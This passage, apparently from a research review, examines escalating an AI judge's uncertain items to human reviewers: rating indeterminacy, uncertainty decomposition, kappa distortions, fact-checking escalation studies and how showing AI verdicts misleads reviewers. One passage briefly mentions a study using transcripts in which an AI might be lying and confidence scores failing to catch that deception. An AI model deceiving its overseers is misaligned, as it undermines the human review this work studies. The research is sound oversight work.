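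These disputes may not all be matters of taste. The raters gave their overall preference first, which could have influenced their answers about attributes. The AI judges' high agreement on attributes also depends on a filter the researchers applied, which counted an attribute judgment only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was swapped. Without that filter, the judges agreed about equally often on attribute comparisons (76.5%) and overall choices (76.7%).

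Some of the judges' disputes were also about facts. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. A team could break down its human reviewers' disagreements the same way. If reviewers disagree about accuracy, they need better evidence. If they agree on every attribute but still choose different winners, the team needs to decide which attributes matter most. The reviewers should work separately and without a shared cue, such as the judge's verdict, which could make them agree for the wrong reason.

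Deciding which attributes matter can bring a judge's verdicts closer to a chosen standard. Cao and colleagues kept each AI judge's attribute judgments fixed and learned new weights for them from the reference labels in each dataset. Average agreement with the reference labels on new items rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. They didn't try this with the human raters' judgments.

### Why a single human label settles little

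Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers would prefer answer A, 40% would prefer answer B, and both preferences are reasonable. If one reviewer labels each such item, the label will be A 60% of the time and will depend largely on who happened to review the item. If two reviewers label each item, they will disagree 48% of the time.

Using one person's label per item as the reference also distorts the measured gain from escalation. Suppose reviewers split 60–40 on every item. A judge that always picks the more popular answer matches a randomly chosen reviewer 60% of the time, but a second reviewer matches the first only 52% of the time. Replacing this judge's verdicts with human labels therefore lowers measured accuracy by 8 points, even though no reviewer has made a mistake. This may partly explain why GPT-4 seemed to match individual voters about as well as they matched each other on the items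 where the judge abstained in Jung and colleagues' study.

A reviewer may consider more than one label correct for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can occur because the reviewer lacks context or because the instructions define a property such as toxicity too loosely. Most rating tasks still require the reviewer to choose only one label.

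Guerdan and colleagues show that this requirement loses information. Raters' votes on two online comments can both split 50–50 between "toxic" and "not toxic" for different reasons. For the first comment, half of the raters think only "toxic" is correct and half think only "not toxic" is. For the second, every rater thinks both labels are defensible and picks one at random. A moderation team that removes anything a reader could reasonably call toxic would want to treat the comments differently, because only half of the raters accept "toxic" for the first comment and all of them accept it for the second.

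Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters must pick one label, their choices reveal which labels they consider reasonable only if the instructions specify what to do when several fit. Without such instructions, collecting more votes doesn't help. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Another is to let them select every label that could apply.

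The rating format can change which AI judge a team adopts. The researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first when raters could select several labels. When raters had to choose one, it ranked seventh and Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first, although Claude was 30% worse than Mistral Small at reproducing human decisions about toxicity.

A team can also leave contested items unresolved and report a range. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a result twice, counting every ambiguous item first as 0 and then as 1. Suppose a team wants to know what share of 1,000 chatbot answers are harmful. It has settled 850 of them, of which 170 are harmful, and the other 150 are open to more than one reading. The share is then between 17% and 32%. That range is wide, but giving each of the 150 a single label would have produced one precise-looking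 number that different reviewers might not reproduce.

### Escalating what the judge does not know

If extra labels can't resolve a real difference of opinion, it makes sense to collect them for other items. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes escalating items on which the judge's prediction of expert opinion is uncertain, instead of items on which the experts are divided. The goal is to estimate how the whole pool of experts would vote, not to find one right label, so a judge that predicts a 50–50 split is correct if the pool is split 50–50.

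Lail separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is disagreement within the pool, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the judge's uncertainty about how the pool's votes would split. More labels reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. A common escalation score, the entropy of the predicted votes, is highest when all labels look equally likely. It is the sum of both kinds of uncertainty, so either can make it high.

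To separate them, the method treats the judge's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human labels, and then adds any real labels the item already has. If the judge predicts that a share q of the pool will choose a label, the prediction is worth λ labels, and c of the n real labels are for that choice, the estimated share is

(λ × q + c) / (λ + n).

Suppose the judge predicts a 50–50 split on two items, and its prediction counts as much as five human labels. The first item has no human labels, while the second has ten, split five to five. Both estimates are 50%, so entropy ranks the items equally. But the first estimate rests on the equivalent of five labels and the second on 15, so their standard deviations are about 20 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. A new label would therefore be more useful on the first item, and the method escalates it first.

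In a test with 500 dice of known bias, the two kinds of uncertainty could be told apart. The judge, GPT-5.6-terra, read descriptions of the dice and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The estimate of the judge's ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with its actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of the die's results, which stood in for disagreement among experts. The judge's stated confidence was a very poor guide to its accuracy, averaging 91 out of 100 for dice with no description and 15 for dice with detailed descriptions, on which its predictions were almost perfect.

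Lail then tested the method on real disagreement, using 3,113 pairs of sentences from the ChaosNLI dataset. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The method was given zero to ten of these labels per pair and could request more for a tenth of the pairs. The error for each pair was the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and actual vote shares for the three labels, which can range from 0 to 2.

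| Rule for choosing which pairs to escalate | Total error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty (entropy) | 8.2 |

Escalating on ignorance removed 83% more error than escalating on total uncertainty, with a 95% interval for the difference of 1.7 to 11.9 units. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did almost as well. Lail explains that the judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every pair, each worth around five labels. Because this weight, λ, was nearly constant, the amount of evidence for a pair depended almost entirely on how many labels it already had.

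In ordinary escalation pipelines, items usually arrive with no human labels, so counting labels can't rank them. If the judge is equally trustworthy on all of them, Lail's method gives nearly the same ranking as entropy. In a simulation where items had equal trust and equal numbers of labels, the method had no advantage. The ChaosNLI result therefore supports it mainly for deciding which partly labelled items need more labels. To improve the first round of escalation, the method would have to identify items on which the judge is less trustworthy, and so far that has worked only on dice and in simulations.

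Jung and colleagues' chain has low confidence when its simulated annotators disagree, so it tends to abstain on items where real annotators also disagree. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid verdicts that many people would reject, but less so if the next step is to ask one person for the answer.

### Why kappas from escalated and random samples are not comparable

Comparing kappa on the escalated set with kappa on a random sample can mislead a team about its reviewers, because kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on the reviewers, and escalation often changes how common each label is. The table shows kappa for two reviewers who err independently and are equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable answers.

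| Set | Share of answers that are acceptable | Each reviewer's accuracy | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.39 |
| Escalated, equally hard | 50% | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Escalated, harder | 50% | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |

In the second row, kappa rises from 0.39 to 0.64 although the reviewers are no better than before. In the third, they make twice as many mistakes as on the random sample but kappa hardly changes, so a team that looked only at kappa would conclude that the escalated items were about as easy as the others.

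Shifts of this size are realistic. In the chest X-ray test by Pesenti and colleagues, the rare positive cases were about four to five times as common in the deferred set as in the whole dataset. The balance can also shift the other way, which lowers kappa even when reviewers are just as accurate. It is safer to compare raw agreement and how often reviewers chose each label in both sets, or to compare the escalated set with a random sample that has the same label balance.

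Small samples make the problem worse. In tasks where one label was rare, changing the label on just one of the 100 texts that Nakamura and colleagues used could change chance-corrected agreement substantially. Many sets of escalated cases are no larger than that.

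## Does escalation improve the fact-checking of chatbot sentences?

Factual claims can usually be checked, so people reviewing them should have a better chance of correcting an AI judge than people choosing between two jokes. When Jain and colleagues escalated 15% of a chatbot's sentences to crowd workers, the accuracy of the final labels rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. Two studies from 2026, which used newer models and set their thresholds on separate data, found average gains close to zero.

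### The sentences and the people who checked them

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim, from an answer about green lakes, is that certain nutrients act as fertilizers for algae. Three people trained in fact-checking rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating became the reference label. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought contained nothing to check, which probably removed some of the more ambiguous cases.

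The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on written examples of people checking facts. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, picked out quotations and explained whether they supported the claim. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it did. The rater ran 50 times on each sentence. About 33 of those runs passed a formatting check, and the AI's confidence was the vote share among them.

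In the first wave of human ratings, people recruited through Prolific checked all 1,918 sentences between them, doing their own web research without help from the AI. Prolific had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and their training was a short tutorial and a quiz. Each sentence received 5.3 ratings on average. The researchers counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", and treated "can't confidently assess" as a mistake.

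Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority label for each sentence, with ties counted as "inaccurate", raised this to 80.6%, still well below the AI's 87.7%.

### Why people beat the AI on the escalated sentences

With a confidence threshold of 0.62, the AI escalated 280 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of them, and the human majority was right on 71.3%. The gain formula gives 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points, which matches the reported rise to 89.3%. Human review produced about 30 more correct labels than the AI alone.

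The escalated sentences were harder for people as well. The human majority was right on 80.6% of all sentences and 71.3% of the escalated ones, which implies about 82% on the kept ones. The same calculation gives about 92% for the AI. Human accuracy was therefore 11 points lower on the escalated sentences than on the kept ones, while the AI's was 32 points lower. As a result, the AI was 10 points more accurate than the human majority on the kept sentences but 11 points less accurate on the escalated ones.

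The size of the drop in human accuracy is slightly uncertain because the paper's appendix gives the majority's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. If 84.7% is correct, people were right on about 87% of the kept sentences and the drop was nearly 16 points. The gain would be the same either way.

Jain and colleagues say two conditions made the gain possible. First, the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated, so it was often wrong on the sentences where its confidence was low. Second, human and AI errors were partly independent, so people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on those sentences.

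The raters' errors were only partly independent of the AI's. In a second wave, raters working without assistance correctly judged about 71% of the escalated sentences that the AI had got right and about 61% of those it had got wrong. If one such rater had replaced the AI on each of the 280 sentences, the raters would have corrected about 68 of the AI's 111 errors but overturned about 49 of its 169 correct verdicts, for a net gain of about 19 correct verdicts.

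Raising the threshold sends people more sentences, but soon these are ones on which the AI is more accurate than they are.

| Confidence threshold | Sentences sent to people | Accuracy of final labels |
|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0 | 87.7% |
| 0.62 | 280 | 89.3% |
| About 0.74 | About 600 | About 87.7% |
| 1 | 1,918 | 80.6% |

The gain from escalation disappears at a threshold of about 0.74. About 330 sentences had confidence between 0.62 and 0.75, and to cancel the 30 extra correct labels, the human majority must have been roughly 9 points less accurate than the AI on those sentences. A team that doubled its reviewing budget as a precaution would have ended up no more accurate than the AI alone.

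No threshold would have let reviewers fix most of the AI's errors without checking many sentences. The AI made about 236 errors, and at the threshold of 0.62, about 125 of them were in sentences that were not escalated. Even if reviewers had judged all 280 escalated sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

### What majority voting added, and what it cost

The 89.3% figure depends on about five people rating each escalated sentence. The second wave of raters gives an idea of what one person per sentence would have achieved.

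| Human label on each escalated sentence | Ratings needed | Accuracy | Correct labels gained over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 280 | 67.3% | About 19 |
| Majority of about five | About 1,490 | 71.3% | About 30 |

Escalation gains about 1.0 point with one rater and 1.6 with majority voting. Each additional correct label takes about 15 ratings with single raters and about 50 with majority voting. The extra 1,210 ratings for majority voting add only 11 correct labels, or one for every 110 ratings. These figures are approximate because the two rows come from different groups of people and one of the paper's charts gives 69.3% for the single raters. A later wave of more practised raters allows a cleaner comparison. The pipeline reached 89.7% with their individual ratings and 90.3% with their majority labels, which implies a difference of about 4 points on the escalated sentences.

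If raters made their mistakes independently, five raters who are each right 67.3% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 80% of sentences, not the actual 71%. The shortfall suggests that on many escalated sentences, most people gave the wrong answer, perhaps because they found the same misleading web page, and more votes can't correct those errors.

A team that wants the majority of three ratings on a yes-or-no question can avoid some of the cost by collecting the third only when the first two conflict, because a third rating can't change the majority when two raters agree. Two raters who are each right 67% of the time and err independently would agree on 56% of sentences, and those sentences wouldn't need a third rating.

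Paying people for accuracy made little difference overall. Jain and colleagues offered another group a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Without AI assistance, this group was right on 68.9% of the escalated sentences, compared with 67.3% for people without the bonus, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bonus group did better on the sentences that the AI had got wrong (67% versus 61%), but that difference was only just significant.

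### How much the result depends on the study's design

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their method: they chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. Picking the best of many thresholds favours one at which the AI happened to do badly. With 280 sentences, chance alone could easily move the AI's accuracy by 3 points. If the AI were 63.5% accurate on new sentences with similar confidence, the gain would fall to 1.1 points.

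Later groups of raters also beat the AI on the 280 sentences, which is some reassurance about the human raters' performance. But they rated the same sentences, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the AI's 60.5% was unusually low.

Even without this problem, the estimate is imprecise. The difference between the pipeline and the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the 30 extra correct labels are the errors people fixed minus the correct verdicts they overturned. If people changed about 120 verdicts, a rough 95% interval for the gain is 0.5 to 2.7 points.

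The reference labels are also human judgments. Jain and colleagues checked some of them and found them very accurate, but the labels are most likely to be wrong on the sentences hardest to verify, and crowd workers may make the same mistakes as the trained raters. Suppose the reference is wrong on 28 of the 280 escalated sentences, and the crowd majority repeats the mistake on 70% of those while the AI repeats it on half. The crowd's true accuracy would then be about 67% instead of 71%, the AI's would still be 60.5%, and the real gain from escalation would be 1.0 point. Errors in the reference could instead favor the AI, since it learned from human fact-checkers and may have learned to make the same mistakes.

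Using crowd workers probably reduced the gain. If trained fact-checkers matched the reference label on 85% of the escalated sentences, for example, the gain would be 3.6 points. The study did not measure how well one trained rater would do.

### Why most human-AI combinations lose to the better party

Even a gain of 1.6 points is better than the usual result of combining people with AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

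The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. One of the pooled experiments paired people with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help.

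Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person received input from the AI and then made the final decision, so the result depended on how well that person knew when to trust it.

In the fact-checking pipeline, the AI and people together did better than either alone, even though the AI was better than people overall. This seems to contradict the pattern, but the people never had to judge whether to trust the AI. A threshold determined whether each sentence went to the AI or to people, and people were better than the AI on the sentences they received.

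The meta-analysis provides little direct evidence that dividing the work this way generally succeeds. Only three of its experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and the AI in advance. Their average gain over the better of the two alone was 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

### Results with newer models

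Rishub Jain, a lead author of the DeepMind study, also led two follow-ups that tested routing on a wider range of tasks. In the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) paired crowd workers with GPT-5-mini on questions covering factual knowledge, long documents, expert-level science and deception detection. They fitted the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier study.

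GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. The researchers estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't distinguish a slight gain from none.

The closest match to fact-checking was a set of 180 questions that require web searches. Routing raised accuracy on these questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, nearly the same gain as in the DeepMind study, but the difference is only three questions.

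Xu and colleagues also compared people with the AI on the questions where its confidence was lowest, usually the bottom tenth of each set.

| | Jain and colleagues, chatbot sentences | Xu and colleagues, all tasks | Xu and colleagues, web-search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| Human majority, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% | 69.4% |
| Number of low-confidence items | 280 | 122 | 20 |
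| AI, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% | 30% |
| Human majority, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% | 45% |

People start with lower overall accuracy than the AI, so they overtake it on low-confidence items only if its accuracy falls further than theirs by more than that initial gap. In the DeepMind study, the gap was 7 points. The AI's accuracy fell by 27 points and people's by 9, so people overtook it. Across the tasks in the follow-up, the AI's accuracy fell by 31 points and people's by 15, a difference of 16 points that fell just short of the initial gap of 19. About a third of the human drop came from the mix of questions, since the low-confidence group contained more of the puzzles that people found hardest. Single raters would have been even less accurate, at 28.4% on the low-confidence questions.

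The second follow-up chose tasks on which people and the AI were more evenly matched. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans for robots and transcripts in which an AI might be lying. They excluded tasks on which their screening model scored 70% or more. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%.

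The human majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a system that always followed whichever was right would have reached 78.0% accuracy. Sonnet was right and the majority wrong on 15.5%. By the gain formula, escalation improves on the AI only if it sends people more items of the first kind than of the second.

The routing methods did not separate these items well enough. Shi and colleagues compared 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the raters or the AI alone, whichever was better. This standard is stricter than beating the AI, because the pipeline also had to beat people on tasks where they were better. Half of the combinations used raters who had AI assistance, so the average does not measure only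 independent human review.

Weak confidence scores were a large part of the problem. A randomly chosen wrong answer had lower stated confidence than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where chance would give 50%. Calibration does not necessarily fix this. Lowering every score by the same amount can make an overconfident AI's scores more accurate, but it doesn't change how its answers rank, so escalating the bottom 15% would select the same items. Xu and colleagues found that confidence was no better than chance at identifying GPT-5-mini's errors in the deception tasks, even though people caught some kinds of deception that the model missed.

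Adding people to a single model could still have improved results more than adding a second model. Perfect routing between people and either Sonnet or Gemini would have reached 78–79% on the test items, compared with 75% for perfect routing between the two models, because the models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's errors.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem in their own data that affects any study using majority labels. One set of questions had about seven votes each from unassisted people, because it included ratings from before they built their platform, but only about three from assisted people. The unassisted group looked more accurate only because it had more voters, so the researchers removed the older ratings to make the comparison fair. A team that tests its pipeline with five reviewers per item and then runs it with one could overestimate its gain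 in the same way.

On some factual tasks, newer models make very few errors for reviewers to correct. GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of one set of short factual questions, compared with 81.7% for the human majority, and Xu and colleagues left that set out of their routing tests. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed a language model's 40 least confident decisions about information from clinical-trial documents and confirmed 35 of them. Seeing the model's decisions may have inclined them to agree, but if they were right, the model was 87.5% accurate even on these items. Reviewers who were right on 71% of such items, like the crowd majority in the DeepMind study, would have made the labels worse.

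## Which AI help misleads fact-checkers on escalated sentences

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers improved on the AI rater's labels without any help from it. The AI had already searched the web, picked out quotations and argued for a verdict on each of the 280 escalated sentences, so the researchers also tested whether raters would do better if they saw some of this work. Search results and quotations made raters new to the task more accurate. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them on sentences the AI had got right but misled them on those it had got wrong. Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them everything made their labels worse.

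### What the ten groups saw

Jain and colleagues split a pool of raters into ten groups with no members in common. One group worked unassisted. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, which consisted of:

- search results: the AI's queries, with links and snippets from the pages they returned
- evidence: the quotations the AI had selected, copied word for word from those pages
- reasoning: the factual claims in the sentence, each with a short explanation of whether the evidence supported it
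- verdict: "accurate" or "inaccurate"
- confidence: a level and a percentage, such as "low (65%)"

One group saw only the search results, and another also saw the evidence. Six groups saw combinations that included reasoning, a verdict or confidence, and the last saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. All nine groups saw a warning that the material could be misleading. Each group had about 72 people, and each person rated about 36 sentences.

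There was good reason to expect harm, since the AI was less accurate than unassisted raters on these sentences.

### How to measure over-reliance

Overall accuracy can hide two opposite effects, so the researchers divided the 280 sentences into about 169 that the AI got right and 111 that it got wrong. They defined under-reliance as how often assisted raters gave the wrong label when the AI was right, and over-reliance as how much less accurate they were than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. The comparison is necessary because even unassisted raters mislabelled 38.5% of those 111 sentences.

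The definition of under-reliance does not compare assisted raters with unassisted ones. Unassisted raters, who could not have ignored the AI because they never saw its output, also mislabelled 28.7% of the sentences it had got right. The gain over the unassisted group is therefore a better measure of how much the AI helped.

Other studies define over-reliance differently. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) counted how often people's answers matched the AI's when the AI was wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case only if a person's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong and the person then changed the answer. The second method tracks individual decisions, but it requires a first answer and can't measure reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start.

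The three methods can give very different figures for the same behaviour. Suppose 100 reviewers see a wrong AI verdict and 55 of them make the same mistake, when only 40 would have made it without seeing the verdict. The rate of agreement with the AI's error is 55%, while the comparison with unassisted reviewers shows accuracy 15 points lower. If 20 reviewers switched to the wrong answer and five switched away from it, counting changed answers gives 20 cases of over-reliance among the 60 reviewers who were right at first.

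### What evidence and verdicts did to accuracy

The table shows the average accuracy of single raters on the escalated sentences.

| What raters saw | AI right (169 sentences) | AI wrong (111 sentences) | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

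The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.

Search results with evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy (p = 0.023). It rose by 8 points where the AI was right and by 2.5 points where the AI was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict had much larger effects. Compared with working unassisted, a rater would get about 25 more sentences right among the 169 the AI judged correctly, but about 18 fewer among the 111 it got wrong. When raters also saw the AI's confidence, their accuracy was 84% where the AI was right, but they still did significantly worse than the unassisted group where it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered accuracy on the AI's errors. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

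The fact-checkers had some ability to tell good AI verdicts from bad ones. When they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the quotations, they corrected about half of the answers that could improve and spoiled about a quarter of those that could get worse. In the Serengeti experiment, where people saw only a prediction, the two rates were about equal. But the AI was wrong on 40% of the sentences escalated to the fact-checkers, and the harm on those sentences cancelled most of the benefit.

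The case against showing reasoning with a verdict is stronger than the case for showing evidence alone. The loss when the AI was wrong was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Evidence alone gave the best result of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, but if no form of help had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be nearly one in five. Evidence alone significantly outperformed only two of the other eight forms of help.

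The AI's evidence did no harm on sentences where its verdict was wrong, perhaps because the AI sometimes found the right page but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who read the quotation could still reach the right verdict. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted sentences by the final verdict, not by the quality of the evidence. Their result therefore averages over good and bad quotations, and consistently misleading quotations could still do harm.

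Written reasoning may also discourage people from checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged claims and an AI's predictions about them, and could open the underlying evidence. They used the evidence throughout, but less often when they also had a written explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises the same experiment, found no more over-reliance with explanations than without. Participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Reasoning may therefore be less dangerous when people can easily check it, although the fact-checkers in the DeepMind experiment had the quotations on the same screen and still followed many wrong verdicts.

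### When a verdict is worth showing

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of sentences that the AI gets right, and suppose raters' accuracy on each kind of sentence stays as it was in the experiment. Their overall accuracy, in percent, would be

evidence alone: 79.3 × p + 64 × (1 − p)

evidence, reasoning and verdict: 86 × p + 45 × (1 − p).

Showing the reasoning and verdict is better when p is above about 74%, but above about 76% the AI alone is more accurate than either group of raters. A single rater should therefore see the verdict and also have the final say only in the narrow range between these limits. The limits are rough, but the same problem is likely to arise in other pipelines, because an AI's verdict is least useful on the items it escalates.

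Jain and colleagues later varied the kind of help according to the AI's confidence. This worked no better than showing one kind throughout, probably because the AI alone was still more accurate on the sentences where its reasoning and verdict would have helped most.

Showing reviewers the AI's verdict makes more sense if they are less accurate than the AI and a person must still make the decision. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether court filings met a set of requirements. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who saw its recommendations accepted some wrong ones that unassisted reviewers would have caught, but they gained more from the correct ones.

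On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right. Where the model was wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind study's definition, because raters did no worse on the model's errors than they had unassisted.

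Raters tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The second might have been more useful if they had considered it properly. The extra human accuracy did not improve the final labels either. The best pipeline reached 69.3% with or without the two suggestions.

### Why two opposed arguments helped so little

In the DeepMind experiment, one group of raters saw a full argument that the sentence was accurate beside a full argument that it was inaccurate, each with its own evidence but no confidence score. Seeing both arguments should make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking, and these raters did not over-rely on the AI. But the AI's help also didn't improve their accuracy where it was right. They were right on 64.9% of the escalated sentences, the lowest of the ten groups, although not significantly below the unassisted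 raters.

Jain and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so the arguments may have been weak. The raters also had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version and may have ignored it.

Earlier experiments found a similar trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who saw a wrong explanation judged 35% of claims correctly. Showing them explanations for both sides raised this to 56%, but lowered accuracy on claims where the single explanation had been right. Overall, people who saw both explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only retrieved passages. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people guessed an answer, saw a language model's answer and could then question the model. Those who also saw arguments for both possible answers were no more accurate overall, but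 were more accurate when the model was wrong.

Opposed arguments seem most useful where the AI is often wrong, so they should suit escalated sentences. But the DeepMind raters showed no clear improvement even on the sentences the AI had got wrong, and two full arguments take much longer to read than a list of quotations.

### How much of the 91.3% came from the evidence

The ten-group experiment had too few ratings per sentence to test majority labels properly, so Jain and colleagues reran the evidence version with 264 people. Single raters were right on 75.1% of the escalated sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5%. With these majority labels, the whole pipeline was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% for unassisted human review and 87.7% for the AI alone.

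The gain formula gives 280/1,918 × (84.5 − 60.5), or about 3.5 points. Human review with evidence produced about 67 more correct labels than the AI alone, more than twice the gain from unassisted review.

But the raters who saw the evidence may also have had more practice, since the unassisted labels came from the first wave of the study, while the follow-up was open to anyone who had taken part in the earlier waves. When the researchers later collected unassisted majority labels from practised raters, the pipeline reached 90.3%, which is half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The comparison is imperfect because these raters had probably had even more practice than those in the follow-up, which would raise their accuracy, but they gave fewer ratings per sentence, which would make the majority label less accurate.

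Evidence also takes time to read. Raters in the follow-up completed 14.8 ratings an hour, compared with 25.2 in the first, unassisted wave. Some of the difference is due to the follow-up using only sentences on which the AI had fairly low confidence. But within the ten-group experiment, every form of help slowed raters down, and evidence was among those that slowed them most.

### What happened when the raters had more practice

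In the last wave, the researchers tested four conditions on the whole dataset, with an average of 471 people in each. Unassisted single raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. They were right on 74.1% of the escalated sentences, compared with 67.3% for the unassisted group in the ten-group experiment.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference, because the unassisted raters had nearly caught up. The pipeline's accuracy implies that single raters with evidence were right on about 75.6% of the escalated sentences, only slightly above the earlier group's 73.3%. Perhaps the quotations had mainly made up for newcomers' poor searching, and practised raters could now find the evidence themselves.

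Showing raters the AI's complete output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence score, lowered individual raters' accuracy on the escalated sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). With majority labels, the pipeline scored 88.9% instead of 90.3%. The raters were still more accurate than the AI on these sentences, but more than half of the gain from human review was lost. Showing them the reasoning and verdict without the confidence score did not significantly change their accuracy on these sentences.

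In the copying model, the loss grows with the raters' lead over the AI, which helps to explain why the same screen hurt better raters more. The AI stayed at 60.5% while unassisted raters improved from 67.3% to 74.1%, so the gap between them doubled from 6.8 to 13.6 points, and each copied verdict did twice as much harm on average. With the 13.6-point gap, the model predicts a loss of 4.1 points if raters copied about 30% of the verdicts.

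Jain and colleagues attribute the raters' improvement to experience with the study's task and with other teams' fact-checking tasks, but that isn't certain. Weaker raters may also have dropped out, and some people may have recognised sentences from earlier waves. Whatever the cause, the people using the interface had become more accurate, so the help that suited the earlier groups no longer suited them.

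A team that tests a review screen once, on new recruits, could therefore keep using it long after it starts making labels worse. The team wouldn't see this in the average accuracy of assisted reviewers, which can hold steady while unassisted reviewers overtake them. It could find out by hiding the AI's output on a random share of escalated items and comparing accuracy with and without it. The team would need to repeat the test when it changes the AI, because a more accurate model's verdict might be worth showing again.

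Paying reviewers for accuracy was not a reliable substitute for changing what the screen shows them. In the DeepMind study, among raters who could earn a bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on its errors than those without help (p < 0.001). *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), however, found that people with money at stake were more likely to override AI advice and were more accurate. But money did little to make people who had advice more willing to say "I don't know". Without money at stake, people declined to answer about 35% of the time when they had no advice and 1% when they had it. With money at stake, people who had advice still declined only 7% of the time. In an escalation pipeline, the team can use "I don't know" answers to identify items that need an expert, and advice could remove most of those answers.

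### Does it help to ask for an answer first?

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must think before accepting a suggestion, for instance by asking for their own answer first.

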